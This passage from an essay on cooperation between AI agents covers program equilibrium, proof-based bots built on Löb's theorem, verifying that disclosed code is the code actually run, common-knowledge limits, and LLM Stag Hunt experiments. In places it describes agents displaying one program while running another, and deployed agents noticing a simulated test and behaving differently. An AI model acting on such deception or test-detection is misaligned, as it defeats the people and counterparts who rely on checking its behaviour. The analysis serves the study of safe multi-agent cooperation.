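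The joint lottery has a similar weakness, because the devices punish each other whenever their plans differ. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their construction takes substantial coordination to achieve anything better. Owners could all download one standard file, but the first to fix a bug would then trigger the punishment. Owners who could agree on every character of a file could probably have signed a contract instead.

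A better program would treat two programs alike whenever they act alike. The two main approaches are running the other program to see what it does and proving what it will do.

### Running the other program

A's program can simulate B's program and copy its move. But if B's program does the same, each simulation starts another and neither program ever produces an answer. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this by having the program cooperate with a small probability, ε, without running a simulation. The rest of the time, it simulates the other program with itself as the opponent and copies the resulting move.

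When two such programs meet, A either cooperates at once or simulates B. The simulated B either cooperates at once or simulates A, and so on. The chain stops at each level with probability ε, so the chance that it contains at least *n* simulations is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. If ε is 0.1, the chain contains nine simulations on average and reaches fifty only about once in 200 runs. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each program above it copies the one it simulated, so the real A cooperates too. The same reasoning applies to B, so the pair always cooperates, even though each program cooperates without simulating the other only 10 per cent of the time.

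Suppose B always defects. A cooperates blindly with probability ε, in which case B gets 3. Otherwise A sees the simulated B defect and defects too, so B gets 1. B's expected payoff is therefore 3ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 2ε. B would get 2 by cooperating, so it gains nothing by defecting as long as ε is at most 1/2.

B cannot gain by cooperating only some of the time either. If B's program cooperates with probability *r* when it faces A's, then A cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*r*, and B's expected payoff is 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)*r*. When ε is below 1/2, this rises with *r*, so B does best by always cooperating. This assumes that B's program behaves the same way in the simulation as in reality, which is reasonable here because it receives the same input both times.

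Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move. The simulation replaces the previous round. He generalizes the method to turn other strategies for repeated two-player games into programs for games played once.

A still loses a little to an agent that always defects, averaging 1 − ε when it could have had 1 by defecting. Lowering ε reduces this loss but lengthens the chain of simulations. At ε = 0.01 the loss is only 0.01, but a pair of these programs needs 99 nested simulations on average, which would take a lot of computation if each one meant running a large AI system.

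### Three or more players

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, show that the method breaks down if each program has to simulate two others. Each simulation can start two more, so simulations may multiply faster than they end. If ε is 0.1, the process has only about an 11 per cent chance of ever stopping.

Each program could instead pick one of the others at random and simulate only that one. This works in a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, where an agent can punish everyone by defecting. It fails when the punishment has to target the guilty player. If A simulates B and sees it defect, B may have been punishing C for defecting in a nested simulation, so A cannot tell which of them defected first.

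Cooper and colleagues solve the problem with a sequence of random numbers that all the programs can see. Each program counts the numbers that come before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, the program acts at once. Otherwise it simulates all the programs, itself included, but gives them the same sequence with one or more numbers removed from the front. This lowers their counts, so the nested simulations must eventually end. The programs still repeat a great deal of work. For small values of ε their expected running time is infinite, but storing the results of earlier simulations makes it finite. Cooper and colleagues prove that these programs can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player more than its punishment level, including payoffs that require the players to coordinate their random choices.

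Without shared random numbers, the result is weaker. In one example, three pirates have 30 gold pieces, and each gets 10 if they all cooperate. If only the first pirate defects, he gets 14 and the others get nothing. The others can stop him only if both hire lawyers, in which case everyone gets 9. Suppose he defects three quarters of the time, and each of the others detects this and hires a lawyer three quarters of the time. If they detect it independently, both have lawyers only 9/16 of the time, and the first pirate averages 10.75, more than the 10 he would get by cooperating. With shared random numbers, the others would see the same simulated history and act together. Cooper and colleagues show that, without shared random numbers, no program that relies only on simulation can sustain full cooperation among the pirates, given some mild restrictions on programs that never finish.

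This obstacle doesn't arise in games where each player's act changes everyone's payoffs by fixed amounts, regardless of what the others do. The Prisoner's Dilemma used here is such a game because cooperating always lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. In these games, simulation can sustain any payoffs that the players can produce by acting independently, provided each player gets more than its punishment level. This holds even with three or more players and no shared random numbers.

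### Proving that the other will cooperate

An agent can also analyse the other program without running it. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) develops this approach. Its best-known program, FairBot, searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if such a proof exists and defects otherwise.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other rather than getting stuck, even though each has to work out what the other will do before it chooses. This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. The theorem is that if a proof system can prove □*p* → *p*, it can also prove *p*, where □*p* means "there is a proof of *p*".

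Let *a* stand for "A cooperates", *b* for "B cooperates" and *c* for "both cooperate". The argument takes four steps:

1. By the design of the programs, *a* is true exactly when □*b* is, and *b* is true exactly when □*a* is.
2. If there is a proof of *c*, there are also proofs of *a* and of *b*. By step 1, both agents then cooperate. So □*c* → *c*.
3. Anyone who can read the two programs can carry out step 2 as a formal proof, so the system proves □*c* → *c*. By Löb's theorem, it also proves *c*.
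4. There are therefore proofs of *a* and of *b*. Each FairBot finds the proof it is looking for, and both cooperate.

The proof of Löb's theorem is short. Logicians can construct a sentence *s* that is equivalent to "if there is a proof of this sentence, then *c*". Suppose there is a proof of *s*. Then there is a proof that □*s* implies *c*. There is also a proof of □*s*, because one can check the proof of *s* step by step. Together these give a proof of *c*, and the theorem's assumption that □*c* → *c* then gives *c*. We have shown that if there is a proof of *s*, then *c*. This is equivalent to *s*, so we have proved *s*, and *c* follows.

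The theorem requires the system to first prove □*p* → *p*, which it can't do for most statements, so assuming a statement isn't enough to prove it. The system can meet this requirement for the two FairBots only because their programs make them cooperate when they find the proofs.

FairBots also don't need an extra rule like the one Bartoletti and Zunino added to make crossed promises bind. The programs' conditions refer to proofs, and which proofs exist is a mathematical fact.

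### Proofs of limited length

The argument so far allows the agents to search forever. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study programs that consider only proofs of up to *k* characters before acting. They use a version of Löb's theorem that Critch had proved for this situation. Roughly, if the proof system can prove that a statement is true if it has a sufficiently short proof, then the statement is true for every *k* above some threshold. The length limit for the short proof can be much smaller than *k*, but it must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of *k*.

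The limited version of FairBot is called DUPOC, for "Defect Unless Proof Of Cooperation". Two DUPOCs cooperate when *k* is large enough. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members what would happen in this case, and around 95 per cent predicted that the search would end without finding a proof and the programs would defect.

The results for three related programs are just as surprising.

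| Program | What it tries to prove | What it does with a proof | What it does without one | Result when two copies meet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUPOC | The other will cooperate | Cooperates | Defects | Both cooperate |
| CIMCIC | If it cooperates, so will the other | Cooperates | Defects | Both cooperate |
| CUPOD | The other will defect | Defects | Cooperates | Both defect |
| DIMCID | If it cooperates, the other will defect | Defects | Cooperates | Both defect |

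CUPOD, short for "Cooperate Unless Proof Of Defection", cooperates by default, but two CUPODs with a high enough limit on proof length defect against each other. A proof that they will defect would make them defect, so Löb's theorem applies to defection in the same way as it applied to cooperation. With a limit of ten characters, a CUPOD cooperates even with a program that always defects, because the proof that the program defects is longer than that. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects.

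CIMCIC comes closest to an agent that says "I'll do it if you will". Two CIMCICs cooperate instead of waiting for each other indefinitely, and a CIMCIC also cooperates with a DUPOC. The outcomes of other pairings remain open. Critch and colleagues conjecture that a DUPOC defects against a CUPOD while the CUPOD cooperates, but they couldn't prove it.

As long as its proof system never proves anything false, a DUPOC never cooperates with an agent that defects. Its opponent can get at most 2, which it gets by cooperating in a way the DUPOC can prove, so two DUPOCs are in program equilibrium. Unlike Oesterheld's program, they lose nothing to an agent that always defects. They can also cooperate when their code is worded differently, or even written in different programming languages, as long as each can still find the proof.

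However, a DUPOC also cooperates with an agent that cooperates unconditionally, although it could get 3 by defecting. This helps to sustain a population of agents that defectors can exploit. A more elaborate program called PrudentBot defects against unconditional cooperators, but as of 2022 nobody had shown that it could work with proofs of limited length.

Another obstacle is the time it takes to find proofs. Trying every string of characters in alphabetical order takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues reply that their theorem holds for any search order. If both agents begin with the proof that two DUPOCs cooperate, they finish in a fraction of a second. This shortcut helps only agents whose designers foresaw the pairing, and the paper does not establish how far two programs can differ before it fails. Critch and colleagues conjecture that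 an ordinary computer could run two DUPOCs that use more general search methods.

These results complicate the case for openness. Two CUPODs that can read each other's code defect, but if they couldn't read it, they would find no proof of defection and cooperate. Critch and colleagues therefore advise institutions to adopt a policy like DUPOC's before revealing their inner workings.

### Whether the code shown is the code run

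All these constructions assume that each agent runs the program it shows. In Tennenholtz's game, the shared computer guarantees this because it runs the same files that the programs read. Critch and colleagues simply assume that each agent comes with a valid copy of its own source code. If the assumption fails, A can display a DUPOC and run a program that always defects. B's program proves that the displayed program cooperates, so it cooperates too, and A gets 3 while B gets nothing.

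After reading the program A displays, B has to judge whether A is running it, rather than whether A's promise is true. B should cooperate only if it thinks the chance that A is running that program is above one half, the same threshold as when B had only A's word that it was bound.

The doubt about a copy may be easier to resolve, because a machine can check whether two files are identical. The agents can hand their programs to a host that both owners trust. They can also use a blockchain, where many computers run the same published code and compare the results, so that no owner can secretly substitute another program. Cooper and colleagues mention such programs, called smart contracts, as one application of the theory. A third option is a processor that signs a digital fingerprint of the code it has loaded. Instead of trusting each other, the owners must then trust the host, the operators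 of the network, or the maker of the chip.

They also show only which file ran. An owner can submit an honest program to the shared computer and use a second, undisclosed agent to take back what the program gave. Leskelä raises a similar problem with agents that rewrite themselves to be easy to read. Such an agent could secretly change something in its environment before the inspection, and an inspector who found nothing wrong with the agent could miss the change.

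Leskelä considers a central arbitrator that has far more computing power than the agents and only checks their commitments. Several agents of similar ability could build it together so that none of them could secretly bias it. But she doubts that the gains from better commitments would justify the resources required, and it is unclear how much more capable the arbitrator would have to be. Passing trust along a chain would take fewer resources. If A can check B because they share many components, and B has long experience of C, then A and C may be able to deal through B. This helps only if such links already exist and B is honest about both sides.

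Critch and colleagues defend the assumption more generally. They argue that Nash equilibrium already requires players to understand each other, because each must expect the others to play their part. If players can understand each other that well in a single encounter, they could often use that understanding to reveal commitments instead and reach a better outcome. This is a fair point about games with several equilibria, but it is weaker in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where an agent does better by defecting whatever it believes about the other. Agents can reach mutual defection without understanding each other, so reaching it doesn't show that they could read each other's programs.

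### Programs that nobody can read

Even if A could prove that it had disclosed the right file, B might not be able to understand it. A neural network's program includes millions or billions of numerical weights, with no line that specifies what the network will do if the other agent cooperates. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "representational bottleneck". Feeding one network's weights into another would take an impractical amount of computation, and the weights have no clear meaning on their own. Different sets of weights can also produce the same behaviour.

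The three constructions have this problem to different degrees. Exact matching requires no understanding, so it would work for two agents that ran the same network with the same instructions, but one extra word in the instructions would break it. Proof is much harder. Cooper and colleagues warn that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about a large neural network's output. Proof is limited even for ordinary code, because no general method can determine for every program whether it will behave in a given way, a result known as Rice's theorem.

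Rice's theorem is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because a DUPOC doesn't have to understand every program. It defects against any program it cannot analyse, which gives designers a reason to write programs that others can analyse. An agent that wants cooperation could therefore put its decision in a short, readable program and bind itself to follow the result. Language models can write such programs for each other. A's network would remain opaque, but B would need to understand only the program that decides whether A cooperates. This works if that program actually controls A's decision, so B again has to verify that the code it reads is the code that A runs.

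### Verifying behaviour instead

Simulation is the least demanding method, because B can run A's program without understanding it. Cooper and colleagues give this as a main reason to prefer simulation to proof for opaque systems. B can run a working copy of A against a program that cooperates and one that defects, and see how the copy responds to each.

Let *u* be the probability that A cooperates when it faces a program that cooperates, and let *v* be the probability that A cooperates when it faces one that defects. With these payoffs, B gets 2*u* on average by submitting a program that cooperates and 1 + 2*v* by submitting one that defects, so it should cooperate only if *u* exceeds *v* by more than one half. Knowing only that A usually cooperates isn't enough, because if A cooperates with everyone, B gets more by defecting. Oesterheld's program always cooperates with a cooperator and cooperates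 with a defector with probability ε, so it meets this condition whenever ε is below one half.

This works only if A behaves the same way in the test as in the real encounter. In the theory, the simulated program receives the same input as the real one, so it cannot detect the test. But a deployed AI agent may also consult a clock, a memory of earlier conversations or a website. B would have to reproduce all of these, since any difference could reveal the test to A. A's owner also has to let B run the agent, and a company may refuse if the agent is valuable or contains secrets. A trusted host could run the tests for both sides, but it would need the same access.

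Agents that act partly at random create a further problem, because one test may not reveal enough. In a game that Cooper and colleagues describe, the first player has $3 and can keep it or send it to the second player. Any money sent doubles to $6, and the second player can either keep it all or return $4. Suppose the first player simulates the second player's program once and sends the money if the program returns $4. A program that keeps everything a quarter of the time passes this test three quarters of the time and then earns $3 on average. Its expected payoff is therefore $2.25, compared with $2 for a program that always returns $4. If the first player instead runs two independent tests and requires the program to pass both, the expected payoff from cheating at this rate falls to about $1.69, and no rate of cheating earns more than $2.

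Repeated testing is easy in this game because the second player's program returns the money without testing anyone. If both programs ran two tests, each test would contain two more, and the simulations could multiply without end, as they did with three players. The programs can avoid this by limiting how deeply the tests nest, as Cooper and colleagues do. Alternatively, one owner can submit an unconditional program and leave the testing to the other.

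## The case that common knowledge is needed

Agent A may have good evidence about agent B and still not know what B has learned about A. This matters even when each has made a binding promise to cooperate if the other does, since both keep their promises if both defect. If an outside party enforces the promises with a fine of 2 for defecting while the other agent cooperates, the defector's payoff falls from 3 to 1.

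| A's payoff, then B's | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **A defects** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists call this game a Stag Hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. An agent that defects gets 1 whatever the other does, while an agent that cooperates gets 2 if the other cooperates and 0 if it defects. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both Nash equilibria. The promises have removed the temptation to cheat, but each agent still has to predict what the other will do. A's prediction depends on what A thinks B expects, which depends on what B thinks A expects, and so on. According to the strongest version of the argument, A and B can act together safely only if their commitments are common knowledge.

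### The coordinated attack problem

Computer scientists know this difficulty from a problem that Jim Gray described in 1978. Two divisions of an army are camped on two hills, with the enemy in the valley between them. They will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will be destroyed. The generals have not agreed on a plan, and they can communicate only by sending messengers through the valley, where the enemy may capture them. Neither will attack unless he is certain that the other will attack at the same time.

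Suppose the first general sends "attack at dawn" and the message arrives. The second general now knows the plan, but the first doesn't know that, so the second sends an acknowledgement. If this arrives too, the first general knows that the second knows. But the second can't tell whether it arrived, and worries that the first is still in doubt and won't attack. If the first general acknowledges the acknowledgement, the first can't tell whether that message arrived and has the same worry about the second.

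Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, describe communication as moving a group up through the levels of knowledge that make up common knowledge. Some tasks need only a few levels. One puzzle that needs only two involves two children who have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Both know that at least one child is muddy (the first level), but neither knows that the other knows this (the second). If their father announces it to them both, each child knows that the other would speak up at once on seeing a clean forehead. When neither does, both realize that they are muddy.

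No finite number of levels is enough for the generals. Suppose some procedure never sends one general into battle alone but leads both to attack after enough messages have arrived, and take the smallest number that is enough. This number is at least one, because the generals would not attack without any communication. The general who sent the last message hears nothing afterwards, so he can't tell whether it arrived, and he attacks either way. The other general must then attack even if the message is lost, or the sender would attack alone. Both would therefore attack after one fewer message, which contradicts our choice of the smallest number. A procedure that never sends one general into battle alone therefore never leads to an attack, however many messages get through.

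Halpern and Moses prove that whenever the generals attack under a correct procedure, it must be common knowledge that they are attacking. They also prove that the generals can't reach this state. As *A computer scientist looks at game theory* puts it, the delivery of a message can never become common knowledge on an unreliable channel. *Common knowledge revisited* shows more generally that where delivery is not guaranteed, communication can't create any common knowledge that would not have existed without it. Two agents that exchange signatures over such a network have the same problem as the generals.

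Guaranteed delivery doesn't produce common knowledge if the timing is uncertain. Suppose every message takes either no time or one second, and the recipient can't tell which. One second after sending a message, A knows that B has it. B has to allow for the possibility that the message arrived instantly, so B waits a second after receiving it before concluding that A knows. A then has to allow for B's wait, and each further round of this reasoning takes another second. With perfectly synchronized clocks, A could avoid this by putting the sending time in the message, because both would then know when the second was up. But Halpern and Moses conclude that practical systems can't guarantee perfectly simultaneous action or, strictly speaking, attain common knowledge.

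There are two partial exceptions. If agents base their knowledge on the contents of one shared memory, the levels of knowledge collapse into one, because whatever one agent knows, they all know. Designers can also give every agent the same information before deployment, much as all licensed drivers know what a red light means. A general rule for handling contracts could become common knowledge this way, but a particular commitment that A makes to B after deployment still has to reach B.

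### The electronic mail game

The generals demand certainty, but most agents would accept a small risk of acting alone if the expected gain were large enough. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) showed that coordination can fail even for players who only want to maximize their expected payoff.

Each of two players chooses a safe act or a risky one. The best choice depends on whether the situation is ordinary or special, and the ordinary situation is more likely.

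| Situation | Both play safe | Both play risky | One plays safe, one risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary** | *M* each | 0 each | 0 for safe, −*L* for risky |
| **Special** | 0 each | *M* each | 0 for safe, −*L* for risky |

*M* is positive and *L* is larger than *M*, so a player who takes the risk alone loses more than each would gain if both took it. Only the first player learns which situation they are in. If it is special, his computer automatically sends a message to the second player's computer, and the two computers keep confirming each other's messages until one fails to arrive. Each message is lost with probability ε. Each player then sees how many messages their own computer sent and chooses whether to take the risk.

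The argument that both play safe proceeds by induction:

1. In the ordinary situation, the first player's computer sends nothing. He plays safe, since the risky act never does better there.
2. If the second player receives nothing, either the situation is ordinary or the first message failed. The ordinary situation is much more likely, and the first player plays safe in it, so the second plays safe too.
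3. Suppose the first player's computer sends one message and receives no reply. Either the message failed, which has probability ε, or it arrived and the reply failed, which has probability (1 − ε)ε. The chance that the message failed is therefore 1/(2 − ε), which is more than one half. In that case the second player has received nothing and plays safe. By taking the risk, the first player would probably lose *L* and could at best gain *M*, which is smaller. He plays safe.
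4. If the second player's computer sends one confirmation and hears nothing more, she faces the same odds about her confirmation. If it failed, the first player is in the position of step 3 and plays safe. So she plays safe as well.

The same reasoning applies however many messages arrive. If ε is 0.01, an average of 99 messages arrive before one fails, so both players usually know about the special situation, know that the other knows, and so on for dozens of levels. They still play safe and get nothing. If the situation were common knowledge, they could both play risky in equilibrium and get *M* each.

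*Faulty Communication* finds that the failure still occurs when messages are timed more realistically, and when more than two players meet publicly but never all at once. It may also occur when players can choose whether to communicate. This weakens the objection that the setting is too artificial to matter for real agents.

### What exactly has to be common knowledge

A more recent result seems to broaden the requirement further. In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies*, Sierra Miranda and Studer (2025) conclude that agents need common knowledge of strategies to solve the consensus problem, in which two agents have to agree on a value. In their example, one agent starts with 0 and the other with 1. The agents exchange these numbers over a reliable channel, so the numbers are common knowledge. The first agent's strategy is to choose the smaller number, so it chooses 0 but doesn't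 announce its choice.

Sierra Miranda and Studer prove that the first agent's choice is common knowledge if and only if its strategy is. They count the agents as having agreed only if that choice is common knowledge, so agreement without an announcement requires common knowledge of the strategy. But if the agents only need to choose the same number, it is enough for the second to know that the first chooses the smaller one, because it can then choose 0 itself. The theorem also doesn't cover an agent that announces its choice over a reliable channel.

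Another of their examples is a joint plan that needs two levels of knowledge to succeed, but not a third. In the card game Hanabi, players cooperate to lay cards in order, and each can see everyone's cards except their own. The first player sees that the second has a 1 and the third has a 2. She could tell the second about the 1, but it is more efficient to tell the third about the 2 and let the second work out that she must be holding a 1. The second player can draw this conclusion only if she knows the first player's strategy, and the first can rely on this only if she knows that the second knows her strategy.

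An agent that makes a commitment to influence another is often in the first player's position. It wants the other to know about the commitment, and it wants to know that the other knows. The generals need more than this because they have to act simultaneously and neither accepts any risk of acting alone, though both requirements are open to challenge.

### How confident an agent has to be

A should cooperate only if it thinks B is at least 50% likely to cooperate, the same threshold as in the earlier example where B was unsure whether A was bound. If the payoff from mutual cooperation were 4 instead of 2, 25% would be enough.

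We can apply the electronic mail game to A and B's contract. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the contract is in force, and only A knows whether it is. If it isn't, there is no fine, so A defects. If it is, their computers exchange confirmations as before, with ε = 0.1. If B receives nothing, it thinks the chance that the contract is in force is only about 9 per cent, so it defects. If A sends a message and hears nothing back, the chance that B received it is 0.09/0.19, or about 47 per cent. Cooperating would then earn A at most 0.95, compared with 1 for defecting, so A defects. The induction continues as in Rubinstein's game.

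A's expected payoff from cooperating falls short by only 0.05. If mutual cooperation paid 2.5, A's expected payoff from cooperating after one unanswered message would be 1.18, so A could cooperate, and B could cooperate as soon as it received any message. Rubinstein's players can't do this because he assumes that the loss from acting alone is larger than the gain from acting together. With our example's original payoffs, the induction holds at every positive ε because the chance that an unanswered message arrived is always a little below one half. But the induction stops at the first step if the gain is sufficiently larger than the loss.

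The automatic replies are also partly responsible for preventing cooperation. Suppose A sends one message when the contract is in force, and the system sends no replies. A then learns nothing from B's silence and remains 90 per cent confident that the message arrived. Cooperating gives A an expected payoff of 1.8. When B receives the message, it knows that A sent it, so B can cooperate too. They now cooperate nine times out of ten when the contract is in force, whereas with unlimited confirmations they never did.

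A mediator can have a similar effect. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) changes Rubinstein's game so that a mediator informs both players in the same way, and finds that they can coordinate on the risky act if messages fail rarely enough. Suppose a mediator tells A and B separately that the contract is in force, and each message fails 10 per cent of the time. An agent that receives the message is 90 per cent confident that the other did too, which is well above the threshold of one half.

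Explaining why a single message can do better than a hundred confirmations requires a different measure of how close agents are to common knowledge. *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) replaces certainty with a minimum probability, *p*. A fact is common *p*-belief if everyone thinks it at least *p* likely, everyone thinks it at least *p* likely that everyone does, and so on without end. We can establish this without checking each level by finding an event that has occurred and that, whenever it occurs, leads everyone to think it at least *p* likely that the event has occurred and at least *p* likely that the fact is true.

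With the mediator, the event is that both agents received the message. Whenever it occurs, each agent is certain of the contract and 90 per cent confident that the event has occurred, so the contract is common 0.9-belief. In the game with unlimited confirmations, every agent thinks it slightly more likely than not that its last message failed. The contract can become common 0.47-belief, but however many messages arrive, it can't become the common 0.5-belief that A and B need to cooperate.

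The best reply to the argument from the electronic mail game is that agents can cooperate with near-common belief, which a lossy channel can provide. But the calculations behind this reply assume that both agents understand the payoffs, the chance of failure and the rules for sending messages. Someone has to supply this shared background, perhaps by building the same protocol into both agents. Even then, mutual defection remains an equilibrium, so the agents also need a reason to expect cooperation when the message arrives.

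### Randomised protocols

The generals could also accept some chance of disagreement and try to minimise it. George Varghese and Nancy Lynch published a randomised protocol for this in 1996, and *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (Lehnherr and Rajsbaum, 2026) explains the protocol in terms of what the generals know.

The protocol has *R* rounds, and in each round the generals send each other everything they know. At the start, one general rolls an *R*-sided die and includes the result, called the key, in his messages. Each general tracks his "information level", which starts at 0 and becomes 1 when he hears from the other. It rises to 2 when he learns that the other has reached level 1, and so on. After the last round, a general attacks if both were willing to attack at the start and his level is at least as high as the key.

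The generals' levels never differ by more than one. If the levels are 6 and 5, the generals disagree only if the key is 6. An enemy who can block messages but can't read the key has at most a 1/*R* chance of making one general attack alone. That limit is 10 per cent with ten rounds and 1 per cent with a hundred.

Lehnherr and Rajsbaum prove that no protocol can guarantee a disagreement rate below 1/*R* against such an enemy, a slightly stronger limit than the 1/(*R* + 1) that Varghese and Lynch had proved. The proof uses a series of possible histories, from one in which no messages arrive and a general must hold back to one in which all messages arrive and he must attack. Each history looks the same as the next to one of the generals, so his probability of attacking can't change between them. Within a history, the two generals' probabilities can't differ by more than the permitted disagreement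 rate. The probability of attacking therefore has to rise from 0 to 1 in *R* steps, each no larger than that rate, so the rate must be at least 1/*R*.

This limit applies when every message in every round might fail. If at least one message always gets through in each round, Lehnherr and Rajsbaum's lower limit shrinks in proportion to 1/3ᴿ, where R is the number of rounds, which leaves room for much more reliable protocols. But in both cases, the limit stays above zero for any fixed number of rounds.

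The protocol also assumes that the generals follow it. A general whose level equals the key is supposed to attack, even though he knows that the other's level may be one lower, in which case the other will not attack. An agent that reconsiders at the last moment might refuse, so the protocol is better suited to agents that have already bound themselves to carry out its result.

### Letting one agent move first

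Agents can avoid much of this difficulty if they don't have to act at the same time. Suppose B moves first, and a device automatically carries out A's commitment, cooperating if it detects that B has cooperated and defecting otherwise. Cooperation then requires only that B knows about the commitment and that the device detects B's move.

Neither fact has to be common knowledge. The device responds to the move whether or not A knows that B knew about the commitment. B doesn't need an acknowledgement before acting, because B's payoff depends only on whether the device responds. The chain of expectations ends there because B has already moved and can't change its move in response to A.

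B doesn't need certainty either. Let *p* be the probability that the commitment is genuine and *d* the probability that the device detects B's cooperation. B gets 2*pd* on average by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it should cooperate if *pd* is greater than one half. If both probabilities are 0.9, cooperating earns 1.62. The requirement on *d* is less strict than the three quarters B needed when A could misread moves in either direction, because here the device may miss B's cooperation but never mistakes defection for it. So A never cooperates with a defector, and B bears the remaining risk.

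Sequential moves also make repeated messages useful again. Once B has cooperated, it can keep notifying A's device until a notice arrives. If each notice fails independently 10 per cent of the time, the chance that five in a row fail is one in 100,000. The generals can't use this method because both have to decide by dawn, whereas A can respond whenever a notice arrives. In Halpern and Moses's analysis, simultaneous action requires common knowledge, but weaker states of knowledge, which agents can often attain, are enough when the actions only have to happen eventually or within a set period. If A's commitment expires at midnight, however, B has to cooperate early enough for a notice to get through.

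This solution doesn't work when both agents have to act at once, for example by submitting sealed bids before the same deadline. Neither device can detect the other agent's move before acting, so each has to respond to something earlier, such as the other's signature. Suppose A's device cooperates if it receives B's signature, and B's does the same with A's. If each signature independently fails to arrive 10 per cent of the time, both devices cooperate 81 per cent of the time and neither does 1 per cent of the time. In the remaining 18 per cent, one agent cooperates alone. The arrangement may be worthwhile on average, but now either agent could end up cooperating alone, and further acknowledgements can't remove that risk.

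Agents that move simultaneously can do better if both devices check the same record of signatures at the same point, because then either both find the two signatures or neither does, as in Halpern and Moses's example of shared memory. The same is true of programs that run on one trusted host.

### Language models with unreliable messages

Two experiments from 2026 tested how groups of language models play Stag Hunts when they can't rely on what they hear from one another. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, each in groups made up of its own copies. The agents spoke in a fixed order, and each announced "Stag" or "Hare" with a confidence score and a short justification. An agent that chose Stag got 4 if enough of the group did the same and 0 otherwise, while an agent that chose Hare always got 2. Choosing Stag was therefore worthwhile if the chance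 of success was at least one half, the same threshold as in A and B's game.

Software reversed some agents' choices before the others saw them, and had the same model write a new justification to match. The reversed choices also counted in the game. The agents didn't know how many of them this affected, or which ones.

In groups of five that needed three Stags, when the software reversed the choices of one agent in five, the agents' original choices would have been enough for success in 97.2 per cent of cases, and the groups succeeded just as often. When it reversed the choices of four in five, the original choices would have been enough in 77.8 per cent of cases, but the groups succeeded in only 12.3 per cent.

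The reversals themselves caused most of the collapse. If all five agents choose Stag and the software reverses three of their choices, only two Stags remain and the hunt must fail. The agents whose choices were not reversed became somewhat less willing to choose Stag, but not nearly enough to protect themselves. With four in five agents' choices reversed, they averaged 1.44 points a round, while always choosing Hare would have earned them 2.

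The agents did respond somewhat to what the others announced. Liu and colleagues found that an agent was about 50 percentage points more likely to choose Stag when all earlier announcements were Stag than when none were. A simple rule, which was to estimate the chance of success from the announcements and choose Stag if it was high enough, matched about 83 per cent of the agents' choices, but only 62 per cent of those made by Llama 3.1 8B.

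We can't determine from this experiment how much harm false messages do by themselves, because the software changed the messages and the actions together. The experiment also had no comparable condition without reversals for groups of five. Agents were instructed to help the group reach the best equilibrium, which may have made them keep choosing Stag for longer than self-interested agents would.

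*Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) kept messages separate from actions. In each group, four different models each broadcast one word and then chose Stag or Hare. Everyone got 10 if all four chose Stag. Otherwise, those who chose Stag got 0 and those who chose Hare got 3. The study used six models in 720 trials, most of them five rounds long with 20 trials in each condition.

In one condition, an agent always said "stag" but chose Hare. This made group success impossible, so we can learn little about the models from the fall in full cooperation from 77 per cent to zero. The other agents' individual choices are more informative. They chose Stag 98 per cent of the time in the first round, 43 per cent in the second, once they had seen the deception, and 38 per cent in the fifth, as some models kept trying to cooperate.

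A second set of conditions had no deceiver but limited which messages the agents could see. In the "ring", each agent saw messages from only two of the other three. In the "star", one agent saw everyone's messages and the others saw only that agent's. El Mir and colleagues told only some groups about these limits.

| Rounds in which all four chose Stag | All messages visible | Ring | Star |
|---|---|---|---|
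| **Agents told what they could see** | 70% | 5% | 0% |
| **Agents not told** | 100% | 100% | 80% |

The missing messages did little harm when the agents didn't know about them. El Mir and colleagues conjecture that agents who did know began to worry about what the unseen players intended, which resembles the generals' problem. An agent in the ring that fully trusted its two neighbours would need only a 30 per cent chance that the fourth agent would choose Stag. But the neighbours also know that they can't see everyone, so the agent has to consider whether their doubts will make them choose Hare. Such doubts can lead everyone to choose Hare even if nobody wants to.

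Differences between the prompts make this explanation less certain. The version that disclosed the limits also instructed agents to consider what unseen players might have said and whether it was "safe to cooperate". The silent version omitted this instruction and the number of players, and it hid the past actions of players whose messages an agent couldn't see. Cooperation rates differed between the two versions even when all messages were visible (70 and 100 per cent), so the wording must account for some of the difference. A cleaner test would keep the wording fixed and vary only whether the agents knew that the others had received the same messages.

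## The case for checking conduct instead of intentions

Agents that have to guess what others intend may give up on cooperation even when nobody wants to cheat. People often avoid having to guess by checking conduct instead. A landlord who holds a deposit doesn't need to know whether the tenant is careful, as long as the landlord can inspect the flat and the tenant knows that damage will cost money.

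The same reasoning applies to agents A and B in the Prisoner's Dilemma. B cares about A's intention only because it helps B predict what A will do. If A would lose more by defecting than it would gain, B can predict from A's payoffs alone that A will cooperate. This prediction holds even if A changes its plans, because its payoffs stay the same. B doesn't have to read A's neural network, and it can often check A's conduct easily, for example by seeing whether a payment arrived.

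For this to work, someone has to see what A does, and something A values has to depend on it. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) compares repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts as ways to arrange this. All four leave the agents free to act as they would have in the original game.

### Retaliation in repeated play

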